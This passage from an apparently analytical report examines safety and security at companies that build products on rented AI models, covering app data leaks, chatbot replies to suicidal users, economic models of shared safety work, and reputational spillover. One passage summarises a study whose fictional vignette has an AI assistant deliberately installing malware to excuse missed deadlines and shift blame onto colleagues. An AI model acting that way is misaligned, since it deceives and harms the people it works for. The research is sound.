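Most of the exploitable apps were obscure, with a median of 16 user ratings, although 15% had more than 1,000 and one had 2.3 million. Gao and colleagues do not give ratings for the other 162 apps, which may also have been mostly obscure, so it is unknown whether leak rates vary with popularity. The data also cannot be used to compare leak rates by price, because every app was free to download and the researchers excluded those that charged for their AI features from the start.

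### Apps that expose their users' data

When an app leaks its users' data, the users bear most of the harm. heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that in January 2026, a public list called Firehound named 198 iPhone apps, and outsiders could reach user data in 196 of them. The list exists to name apps that leak, so it can't be used to estimate what share of AI apps do. Its selection criteria are also unclear, some of the apps have nothing to do with AI, and CovertLabs, the security group that runs it, removes apps once their developers fix the problem.

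The researcher behind the list, who goes by Harry, scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same kind of database fault in 103, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Many apps store their data in Firebase, a Google service, where the developer's settings determine who can read it. The faulty apps' settings let strangers read the data. It is unclear how Harry chose the 200 apps, so the result is not a reliable estimate of how common the fault is among AI apps in general.

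The fault is also common outside AI. *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, by MrBruh, describes a scan of the 1.5 million most popular Android apps. About 800,000 had Firebase settings that the scan could read, and 11,126 of those (1.4%) exposed user records. Harry's figure was 52%, but the two are hard to compare because many of the 800,000 apps used Firebase only for usage statistics, and MrBruh looked only for collections of records named "users". AI apps may well be worse than others, but these scans cannot show by how much.

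Some of the exposed apps were large. Five that MrBruh found had 100 million downloads each. Chat & Ask AI, which gives access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and claims more than 50 million users, had the most exposed records on Firehound's list. Harry could read 300 million messages from over 25 million users, including questions about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Codeway, which makes the app, fixed the fault within hours of learning about it. The repair was evidently easy, so a lack of money probably does not explain why the company had not made it earlier.

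Oversecured, a company that sells security scans of mobile apps, audited AI companions and other chatbots on Google Play. One chatbot's code contained the developer's OpenAI credential and a private key to its invoicing system. A companion app let other apps on the same phone insert code into its conversations, which an attacker could use to read the chat history or add fake messages. All the faults Oversecured found were in the software around the model, which was the part it examined. It does not name the apps or say how many it checked, so the audit doesn't show how common these faults are.

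The security company RedAccess looked at a different group of products, made with tools that let people build software by describing it to an AI. In May 2026, it reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on a WIRED report, instead reports that more than 5,000 apps had almost no security and that close to 2,000 of them appeared to expose private data.

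Some of the toolmakers objected that RedAccess had withheld the web addresses they needed to check its findings, and that an app's owner may have made it public on purpose. Axios did confirm several exposures, including details of a health company's clinical trials. But many of these apps were internal tools that employees had built for their own companies, and an app written by AI doesn't necessarily contain an AI model, so the findings are better evidence about inexperienced developers than about integrators.

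### Unsafe conversations

The faults described so far are security faults, which let an outsider reach data or an account. Unsafe model behaviour is a separate problem, in which the product's own replies are dangerous, as the Kumma bear's were. An app with a well-protected database can still encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, so a company has to test for both.

Unsafe behaviour is also harder to measure than whether a server accepts requests from strangers, which is a yes-or-no question. A harmful reply may appear in only one conversation out of ten, and someone has to judge whether it is harmful.

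An integrator that does no safety work of its own may start with a less cautious model than it expects. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the provider's own chatbot and 100 times through an API. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. For the riskiest questions, the models gave direct answers 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the chatbots. Across all the questions, Google's Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its chatbot than through the API.

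The API tests used no system prompt, and Cantor and colleagues expect most finished products to fall between the two rates. A product could also do worse than the bare model, for instance if its system prompt includes an instruction to agree with the user. An integrator therefore cannot rely on trying the provider's own chatbot to learn how its product will behave.

Tests of finished products have found frequent failures. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that Pichowicz and colleagues gave 29 commercial chatbot apps prompts simulating a growing suicidal crisis. None responded adequately, and 48% did not meet even a relaxed standard. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small 2025 pilot study, presented each of ten bots with six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. The two companion bots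 endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight therapy bots endorsed 25%. Evidence on children's products is even more limited, since PIRG tested only a few toys.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, come closest to comparing smaller products with larger ones. They tested 15 of the most visited companion chatbots and 10 of the most visited general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager and told each chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault, and drug or alcohol use, in separate conversations. Two paediatricians judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

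The paediatricians found 22% of the companions' responses appropriate, compared with 83% of the general assistants'. The companions referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 11% of conversations, and the assistants in 73%. The companions were also much less popular, with a median of 1.8 million visits a month against 152 million. But companions have a different purpose from general assistants, and their makers may want them to stay in character and keep the user talking. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to design and how much to size. A website with 1.8 million monthly visits is also far bigger than the smallest integrators.

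A larger test suggests that size alone does not make a product safe. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six fictional people who were thinking about suicide or planning it. It held 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with six products. A second AI model checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or turning the user away from other people. The table gives the share of conversations in which the second model found at least five instances of these behaviours.

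| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Both companion products, Character.AI and Replika, did badly, but so did Grok, a general chatbot from a company that trains its own models. Character.AI is also large, with a reported 20 million monthly users in 2024. Grok fully recognised the user's crisis in 85% of its conversations but still gave harmful replies, so testing only whether a product recognises a crisis would give a misleadingly good result.

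These figures depend on the AI judge, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that may have favoured OpenAI's own product. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias. They also say they cannot tell from their data whether the failures came from training, system prompts, product design or something else.

### Whether low prices, small size or thin margins cause less testing

None of these studies shows that a low price, a small company or a thin margin leads to less testing. Most measured only published information or faults in the product, not testing, and none recorded the companies' margins.

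The studies show that easily detected faults are common in products built on other companies' AI models, and that many developers leave them in place after a warning. These products range in size from tiny to tens of millions of users. The findings are consistent with the theory that thin margins discourage testing, but ignorance or haste would explain them equally well.

Small size could also matter regardless of margins, because a two-person company may have nobody who knows how to secure a server or how a suicidal teenager is likely to talk.

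A better study would compare products of the same kind, such as companion apps, sampled at random from every level of popularity. It would also need to compare apps that rent the same model, because otherwise the safer apps might just have rented a safer model. Gao and colleagues' method of recording app traffic would help, because in many apps the traffic named the model or counted the tokens in each reply. Researchers could combine this information with the provider's published prices and the app's subscription price to roughly estimate the app's gross margin.

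The researchers would then hold the same long conversations with every app, several times each, and with the bare model through its API. Comparing the results would show how much safety each integrator had added or removed. The researchers would also have to ask the companies, in confidence, how much time and money they spent on testing. They could not infer this from the apps' behaviour alone, since a company can install a good filter without testing it, or run tests and ignore the results.

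Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 50% of the apps with thin margins failed, and 30% of the others. Researchers would need about 90 apps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a clear difference would not prove that thin margins caused it, because an inexperienced founder might both set prices badly and test too little. A change in API prices could help settle the question. If one provider raised the price of a model, margins would fall at every integrator that rented it, whether well run or not, but not at integrators that used other providers. If only the first group then cut its testing, lower margins would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to track spending on tests as well as unsafe replies, because some integrators would switch to a cheaper model, which could change their products' behaviour even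 if they tested as much as before.

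## How safety work is divided between provider and integrator

An integrator starts with whatever safety the provider has built into the model and decides how much to add. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, so each has a reason to leave some of it to the other. Economists call this free-riding.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build software on models trained by others. Fourteen described testing for failures, but only five described studying a model's known risks. Eight relied on companies to follow good practice in preventing failures. The interviews don't show whether these developers would have done more if they had trusted other companies less.

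Two economic models describe how providers and integrators divide safety work. A safety rule for integrators can make products less safe in one model but not in the other.

### One provider and one integrator

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds a regulator to their earlier model, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The provider raises it to a level g, and the integrator then raises it to a final level f. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

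Suppose that each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Their payoffs are then:

Provider: f − g²

Integrator: f − (f − g)²

The calculation starts with the integrator because it moves last. If it adds an amount x of safety, it earns x more and pays x², so its best choice is 0.5, whatever the provider has done. The provider can foresee this, so if it contributes g, it expects final safety to be g + 0.5. It gains g from its contribution and pays g², so it also chooses 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 after costs.

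More generally, if each unit of safety brings in revenue r and the provider gets a share δ of it, the provider contributes δr/(2c₀) and the integrator adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁), where c₀ and c₁ are their cost coefficients.

Both companies would earn more if both contributed more. If each contributed 1, final safety would be 2 and each would earn 1. But once the provider had contributed 1, the integrator could earn 1.25 by contributing only 0.5. The provider knows this, so it doesn't rely on the integrator's promise to do more. This happens because each company pays the full cost of its own contribution but receives only half of the revenue from it.

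### How a weak rule can backfire

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.8, and requires nothing of the provider. The product already reaches 1.0, but the rule changes what the integrator would do if the provider did nothing. The integrator would have to add 0.8, instead of the 0.5 it would otherwise choose, or leave the market. It would stay because it would still earn 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

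The provider therefore earns 0.8 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before. Contributing 0.5 would still cost it 0.25 but would now raise its revenue by only 0.2, so it stops contributing. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the integrator's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.16.

In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 reduces safety. If the minimum is lower, the provider prefers to keep contributing 0.5. A minimum above 1 can't reduce safety, but it can leave the integrator earning nothing. At 1.2, for example, the provider contributes about 0.1, just enough to keep the integrator from quitting. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the split is fixed and both companies receive some revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated safety level will reduce safety.

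A second minimum, on the provider, prevents this. If the provider has to contribute at least 0.23, contributing only that much earns it about 0.747, slightly less than the 0.75 it earns by contributing 0.5. It therefore goes back to contributing 0.5. Higher minimums on both companies make each do what the other could not trust it to do, and both earn more.

| Minimum for provider | Minimum for finished product | Provider contributes | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Integrator earns |
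|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. The explanation works only where customers pay for safety, since otherwise neither company would earn anything from additional safety work.

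In another version of the model, the companies choose how much to invest in performance as well as safety. When the regulator sets a safety minimum only for the integrator, the provider puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the integrator. In another example, with three integrators selling different products, a safety minimum for the integrators alone makes two of the three products less safe.

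### When the companies can renegotiate

The equal split in this example is fixed, but in the full model the companies bargain over it after the regulator has announced the rules. In the paper's own example, revenue is 1 per unit and safety without regulation is 0.5. The regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 for the finished product, and the companies choose the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. The provider gets 88% of the revenue, and the integrator's profit falls to zero. The rule still backfires, but safety falls by only 2%, to 0.49.

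Bargaining can also prevent backfiring. Suppose revenue is 2, the minimum is 0.8, and the companies agree to give the provider slightly less than 40% instead of half. The provider would then want to contribute about 0.4, at a cost of about 0.16. Contributing nothing would lose it slightly more than that in revenue, so it keeps contributing. The integrator adds about 0.6, and final safety stays at 1.0. Their combined payoff is about 1.48, compared with 0.96 under the equal split. Companies that bargained this way would avoid backfiring unless the minimum was between about 0.88 and 1.

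A small toymaker, however, usually signs up for a model online at a published price, with no chance to negotiate. Its situation is closer to the fixed split, so a weak rule is more likely to backfire for it than for a large integrator with a negotiated contract.

The risk that a minimum backfires also depends on how much customers will pay for safety. If parents can't judge a toy's safety and would pay only a tenth as much for it, unregulated safety in the example falls from 1.0 to 0.1. Only minimums between 0.075 and 0.1 then backfire, so a regulator that required much more safety than the market already supplied would avoid the problem. Where buyers can't judge safety, the low level companies choose without regulation is therefore a bigger concern than backfiring.

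Laufer and colleagues also assume that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. If they aren't, a provider might contribute nothing because it expects the integrator to reach 0.8, while the integrator ignores the rule because nobody inspects small companies. Final safety would then be only the 0.5 that the integrator added before, half of what it was without the rule.

### Several integrators in competition

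*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing integrators. The provider first decides how much safety work to do, which mainly means collecting data and training the model on it. It then negotiates a fee with each integrator. Next, each integrator decides how much safety work to add. Finally, the integrators compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

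Accidents cost integrators money, through damaged reputations or penalties. For each unit an integrator sells, this cost is b/N^β, where N is the total safety work behind the product, including the provider's. The constant b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly they become rarer as the companies do more safety work. If β is 1, doubling the work halves the number of accidents.

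Let λ be the cost of a unit of safety work, and let A be the profit an integrator loses when its cost per unit sold rises by one. The integrator chooses its own work to minimise Ab/N^β plus λ times that work. An extra unit of work stops being worthwhile when the accident costs it saves, βAb/N^(β+1), equal λ. This gives a target for N:

Target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The integrator makes up any shortfall between the provider's work and the target, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached it. For example, if β is 1, bA is 400 and λ is 1, the target is 20. Each integrator then adds 12 units if the provider's work is worth 8 to it, but only 8 if that work is worth 12. Safety therefore doesn't improve when the provider does more, unless the provider's work is worth more than 20 to each integrator.

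The provider's data is general, so it is less useful for a talking toy than data the toymaker collects. In the model, n units of the provider's data are worth n^ρ units of an integrator's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the provider needs 64 units of data to match 8 of the integrator's.

#### Why competition can increase safety work

An integrator with lower accident costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from customers switching, because the rivals lose them. Each integrator therefore does more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five integrators whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each integrator's target is about 53% above the one that would maximise that profit.

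More competition among integrators can still reduce safety. Each integrator sells less when it has more competitors, so it saves less by reducing the accident cost of each sale. Under the same assumptions, increasing the number of integrators from two to ten lowers the target by a third. But the provider's safety work benefits all its customers, so the provider has more reason to invest when it has more of them. With enough integrators, the provider does all the safety work, and adding more integrators raises total safety.

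#### Why the provider may do too little

In Tsoy's main model, accidents don't directly cost the provider anything, so it profits from safety only because integrators will pay more for a safer AI model. The provider spends money on safety before it negotiates fees with integrators, and each integrator then pays it only part of what the added safety saves them.

Suppose the safety target is 20, each integrator pays the provider half of its savings as a flat fee, and the provider does work worth 8. Each integrator must then add 12. If the provider received all the savings, it would collect four times as much data, worth 16, and each integrator would need to add only 4. Total safety would be 20 either way, but the provider's underinvestment wastes money because every integrator repeats work that the provider could have done once. It makes products less safe only if the provider would otherwise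 have exceeded the target.

Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token. Most API fees depend on usage, which probably discourages providers from investing more.

### Why only one model predicts backfiring

Tsoy finds that the same kind of minimum for finished products never reduces safety. A minimum below the integrators' target has no effect, while a higher one makes the companies reach a higher total, with the provider doing at least as much safety work as before.

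Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified model of costs and their less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. However, Tsoy's cost assumptions would prevent backfiring even with a single integrator, so competition is not needed to explain the difference.

The effect of a provider doing less safety work depends on how the integrator responds. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, each extra unit of safety is worth the same but is more expensive to add than the last. The integrator therefore adds 0.5 units whatever the provider does. A provider that does less has a worse product and less revenue, unless a rule forces the integrator to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of work costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last. The integrator makes up the shortfall up to its target even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the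 provider no new chance to free-ride.

It also matters when the companies negotiate payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split revenue before the provider does its work. If the provider then leaves more work to the integrator, it keeps its share of revenue and pays none of the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has done its work. An integrator with a lot of safety work left can afford to pay less, so the provider bears part of the extra cost. Adding this later negotiation to Laufer and colleagues' model would also prevent backfiring, at least if the fee were a fixed sum.

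Neither model's assumptions fully fit small integrators. Published API prices resemble a split agreed in advance, as in the first model. But the first few safety tests probably find the most common faults, so the benefit of further testing declines, as in the second. If each further round of safety work costs more and prevents fewer accidents than the last, an integrator will fill only part of the gap that a provider leaves, and a weak rule could still backfire.

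Researchers could compare the two models by observing what integrators do when a provider releases a safer AI model. Tsoy's model predicts that integrators will cut back their own filters and tests. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that, without a binding rule, integrators will do as much safety work as before. The studies of integrators' products described earlier did not measure this.

### When integrators bear only part of the cost

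Tsoy's result that competing integrators invest "too much" is compatible with the claim that integrators do too little because others bear the harm, since Tsoy assumes that the integrators bear the accident costs. "Too much" here is also relative to industry profit, which leaves out users. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes what consumers gain from buying the products, but omits the harm that accidents do to them. Even by that measure, the five integrators in the example invest slightly too little, and there would have to be at least eight before they invested too much.

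It is easy to change the assumption about costs. If an integrator bears only a share s of the accident costs, sb replaces b in the formula:

New target = (βsbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) = s^(1/(1+β)) × old target

If β is 1, the target is multiplied by the square root of s, so an integrator that bears a quarter of the costs has half the original target. For the same integrator, the target is about 40% of the original if β is 0.5 and about 63% if β is 2. This calculation holds A constant.

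The next table applies the formula to the example with a target of 20, again with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The last row uses 4%, the largest share of the $5 million accident's cost that the judgment-proof company described earlier could pay. This comparison is rough because Tsoy's model is meant for frequent, smaller errors, not rare disasters.

| Share of accident costs that integrators bear | Integrators' target | Value of provider's work | Each integrator adds | Total safety work | Accident rate |
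|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
| 25% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 times as high |
| 4% | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 times as high |

When the share of accident costs that the integrator expects to pay falls to a quarter, total safety work falls by half, but the integrator's own work falls by five-sixths, from 12 to 2. At 4%, the integrator does no safety work. The provider also cuts back, because integrators that expect to pay for few accidents won't pay the provider much to prevent them.

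Counting the harm to consumers can therefore reverse the conclusion about competition. If the five integrators bear a quarter of the accident costs and consumers bear the rest, each integrator would still do 53% more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, but only about half as much as would be best once the harm to consumers was included.

This last figure assumes that enough safety work could prevent all the harm. But some accidents may be unavoidable, as Tsoy points out in an appendix that adds consumer harm to the model. Safety work lowers an integrator's costs and so lets it sell more, which leads to more unavoidable accidents. If these accidents do enough damage, including consumer harm can lower the best level of safety work instead of raising it.

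In another extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and lets the two companies negotiate the integrator's safety work along with the fee. If the provider takes over costs that the integrator was already paying, it charges a higher fee, and safety stays the same. But making the provider pay costs that had been falling on victims would give the two companies a new reason to prevent accidents, although it could also reduce their profits and so the amount they would spend on safety.

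### Policies that shift profit to the provider

A government could also try to make integrators compete harder on quality, for example by stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this using an economic model in which two integrators pay one provider to train its AI model further on their data. In this setting, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers and the provider. It always lowers the integrators' profits, because they buy more training to keep up with each other and the provider raises its price for that training.

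Government subsidies for computing always raise the provider's profit in this model. They reduce the integrators' profits if computing is expensive enough, because the integrators spend more on preparing data and pay higher fees to use the AI model.

Qian and colleagues' model covers quality in general, not safety. If safety works the same way, helping customers compare the safety of products would give a small integrator a stronger reason to test, because customers could reward it for doing so. But it would also reduce the integrator's profits, leaving it with less to lose from an accident.

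## How one company's failure damages the reputation of others

Tsoy includes damage to an integrator's reputation among the losses it suffers from an accident. But buyers often know too little to blame only the company at fault, so other companies lose customers too.

### Collective reputation

A group of companies shares a collective reputation when outsiders cannot tell the members apart. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) treats this reputation as an aggregate of the members' individual reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by the group's past behavior.

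A shared reputation weakens each company's reason to behave well. Suppose parents estimate the chance that an AI toy will misbehave by giving a quarter of the weight to its maker's record and the rest to the record of AI toys in general. A toymaker that cuts its failure rate from 4% to 2% then lowers the parents' estimate by only about half a percentage point. In Tirole's model, a group's stereotype comes from its history and can form even if its members share no bad trait. Parents could therefore distrust a new toymaker because of earlier companies' failures, and it would gain little by being careful.

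A shared reputation can lead even a profitable company to skip testing. An example is a market with 20 copies of the invented company, each paying API fees of $4 per subscriber and expecting future profits worth $3.4 million. If buyers can tell which company caused an accident, that company loses all its future profits and its $200,000 of assets. Testing saves it $144,000 a year, well above the $60,000 cost. If buyers can't tell, and the $3.4 million loss is split equally among all 20, the company at fault loses only $170,000 of future profits. Including its assets, it has $370,000 at stake, so testing saves it only $14,800 a year and it skips the tests. Every company would be better off if all 20 tested, but none has a financial reason to test alone.

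The other 19 companies together lose $3.23 million, but this is a safety externality only if their products are safer than buyers now believe.

### Where the damage goes

A bad AI product can damage the reputation of the model's provider, of similar products, or of AI as a whole. The provider's reputation suffers only if somebody connects its name with the failure, as the press did with OpenAI and the Kumma teddy bear. Whether the provider deserves the blame depends on what caused the failure. If the model would discuss sex with a child in any toy, the failure is evidence about the provider and every other toy that uses the model, but if the toymaker's own instructions caused the problem, it is evidence about only that toymaker.

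One product's failure hurts similar products when buyers think of them as one category, as parents may with talking bears that look alike in a shop. The widest damage is to the reputation of AI as a whole, which can affect even a bank with a customer-service chatbot. So many companies share this wider loss that hardly any of them has much reason to prevent it.

### Experiments on how suspicion spreads

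*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one AI's misconduct changes people's opinion of other AIs. The study consisted of two online experiments, with 720 and 684 American adults. Each participant read a short fictional story about an assistant, either an AI or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure.

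Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to do bad things, such as breaking the law against orders. In the first experiment, the assistant had no name, and the groups were chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. In the second, it was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the groups' average ratings.

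| Group | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The increases for AIs are large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.8 in the second (calculated from the standard errors in the paper). The increase for humans in general is so small that chance could easily explain it.

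Manoli and colleagues call the difference a double standard, which is a little too strong. In the first experiment, where both groups were narrow, misconduct did not hurt the reputation of chatbots significantly more than that of human assistants. The second experiment widened the groups, gave the assistant a name and asked every participant about both humans and AIs, so it cannot show which of these changes protected humans' reputation. Reading about Ezal's sabotage made participants think worse of other AIs, but they still rated AIs in general as less likely to behave badly than humans in general.

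*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on how people react to AI failures in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. Similar experiments found gaps of 0.35 in a nationally representative sample and 0.34 among people who worked or had trained in technology.

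These gaps are not comparable with Manoli and colleagues' figures, which measure how much misconduct changes opinions. Longoni and colleagues compared an algorithm's failure with a human's, so their gap could arise simply because people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes. To control for this, they told all 502 participants in a further experiment that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations, no smaller than before.

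Participants in that experiment also thought that algorithms were much more alike than people, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Their scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference. The 70% figure does not prove that the belief caused the gap, but the next experiment gives better evidence. When Longoni and colleagues described the failing algorithm as part of a group whose members had little in common, the gap disappeared.

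A careful toymaker might therefore limit the damage from a rival's failure by convincing parents that AI toys differ from one another. But this would be harder to argue honestly about products that run on rented models than about government software. Longoni and colleagues point out that different contractors and agencies build the government's systems, which are probably not much alike. By contrast, almost all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index ran on one of three families of models.

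The loss of trust may also depend on the kind of mistake. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people concluded too much from an AI's failure at a task that humans find easy, since an AI can fail such a task and still do well overall. Almost any adult knows not to help a small child find matches, so a toy that does so may lose more trust than the mistake warrants. The study looked at expectations of an AI's performance, not trust in other companies.

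None of the vignettes involved a purchase, so participants did not have to weigh a failure against a product they wanted, its price or competitors' advertising. Longoni and colleagues asked how willing people were to apply for public services, which is closer to a purchase but still only a stated intention. Participants also gave their opinions minutes after reading about a failure. Manoli and colleagues suggest repeating the questions weeks or months later, since a lower rating might not last. They also excluded about 18% of recruits for misidentifying whether the assistant was an AI or a human, and ordinary newspaper readers may be less attentive than those who remained.

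### Toys after the 2007 recalls

*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) uses sales records to study what buyers did after a safety scare in the American toy market. In 2007, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. (The version published in 2012 counts 212.) About half of the toy recalls concerned lead, and 95% involved toys made in China.

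Parents cannot see lead in a toy, just as they cannot see what makes a chatbot unsafe, and a child can play with the toy for years before anyone notices the effects. When parents heard about the recalls, they had to guess which other toys were dangerous.

Freedman and colleagues used monthly sales estimates for infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, compiled by a market research company from a large panel of shoppers. They focused on the last quarter of each year because about half of all toy sales happen before Christmas. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys in the 2007 season than in 2005. Manufacturers with recalls sold about 30% fewer toys of the affected type, relative to their other toys. But those other toys did no worse than the toys of companies without recalls, and may have done better.

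A company's losses had little to do with how many recalls it had. Mattel, the largest maker of preschool toys, had 12 recalls, but its preschool sales fell by 18% while the whole market fell by 25%, compared with the same season in 2006 and adjusted for sales at the start of each year. Tomy and Russ Berrie, which had no recalls, lost more than the market average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that Mattel sold so many kinds of toys that parents could avoid the recalled kinds and still buy from Mattel. Tomy's preschool business depended heavily on toy vehicles, a category that included the recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains.

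Freedman and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the recalls caused the whole decline. The weakening economy and changing fashions in toys may also have contributed. But book sales were steady and video game sales rose by about 43%, so a general fall in spending is unlikely to explain all of it. In a survey that October, a third of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. Spending on preschool toys fell less than the number sold, which suggests that some parents bought fewer but more expensive toys.

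Some of the lost sales were probably deserved. Most toymakers used Chinese factories, so parents who learned about lead paint in one company's toys had reason to worry about other companies' toys.

Two of the recalls show that buyers can also become suspicious of other companies' products that share a brand with the recalled ones. The toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys in June 2007 and another 200,000 in September. Its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and sales of Thomas vehicles made by other licensed companies fell by 42.9%. Sales of toys with no connection to RC2, Thomas or vehicles fell by 21%. Parents either thought that all Thomas toys were risky or didn't know which ones RC2 had recalled.

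The opposite happened after Mattel recalled figures of Dora the Explorer and other characters in August. Mattel's sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but sales of other kinds of Dora toys, made by other companies, rose by over 40%. Parents evidently still wanted a Dora toy and chose a kind that seemed safe. The Thomas toys were much more alike, which may be why the damage spread further among them. If the same is true of AI products, a scandal over one talking bear should hurt other talking bears more than it hurts a homework app built on the same model.

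### Cars and restaurants

Damage can also spread among companies that have only their home country in common. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studies the 2015 scandal in which Volkswagen turned out to have rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. It uses a statistical model of demand for cars and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period.

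Annual sales of the other German manufacturers fell by 34.6%, and buyers valued each of their vehicles at $2,057 less on average. These manufacturers may have deserved some of this loss, but the result suggests that buyers may group companies by something other than the technology that failed, such as home country. One AI toy's failure could likewise damage the reputation of other AI toys from the same country, whatever models they use.

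Neither the toy study nor the car study shows whether a shared reputation makes companies less careful. Jin and Leslie tested this in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Inspectors gave each restaurant a hygiene score out of 100. Until January 1998, customers almost never saw the scores and inspectors could not fine anyone, so the fear of losing customers was one of the few pressures on restaurants to stay clean.

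Restaurants in a chain share its name, and a customer who falls ill at one may avoid them all. A chain that owns a restaurant has to consider the lost business at all its branches. A franchisee, who pays to run a restaurant under the chain's name, profits only from that restaurant, so it has less reason to spend money on hygiene. Customers usually can't tell which restaurants are franchises.

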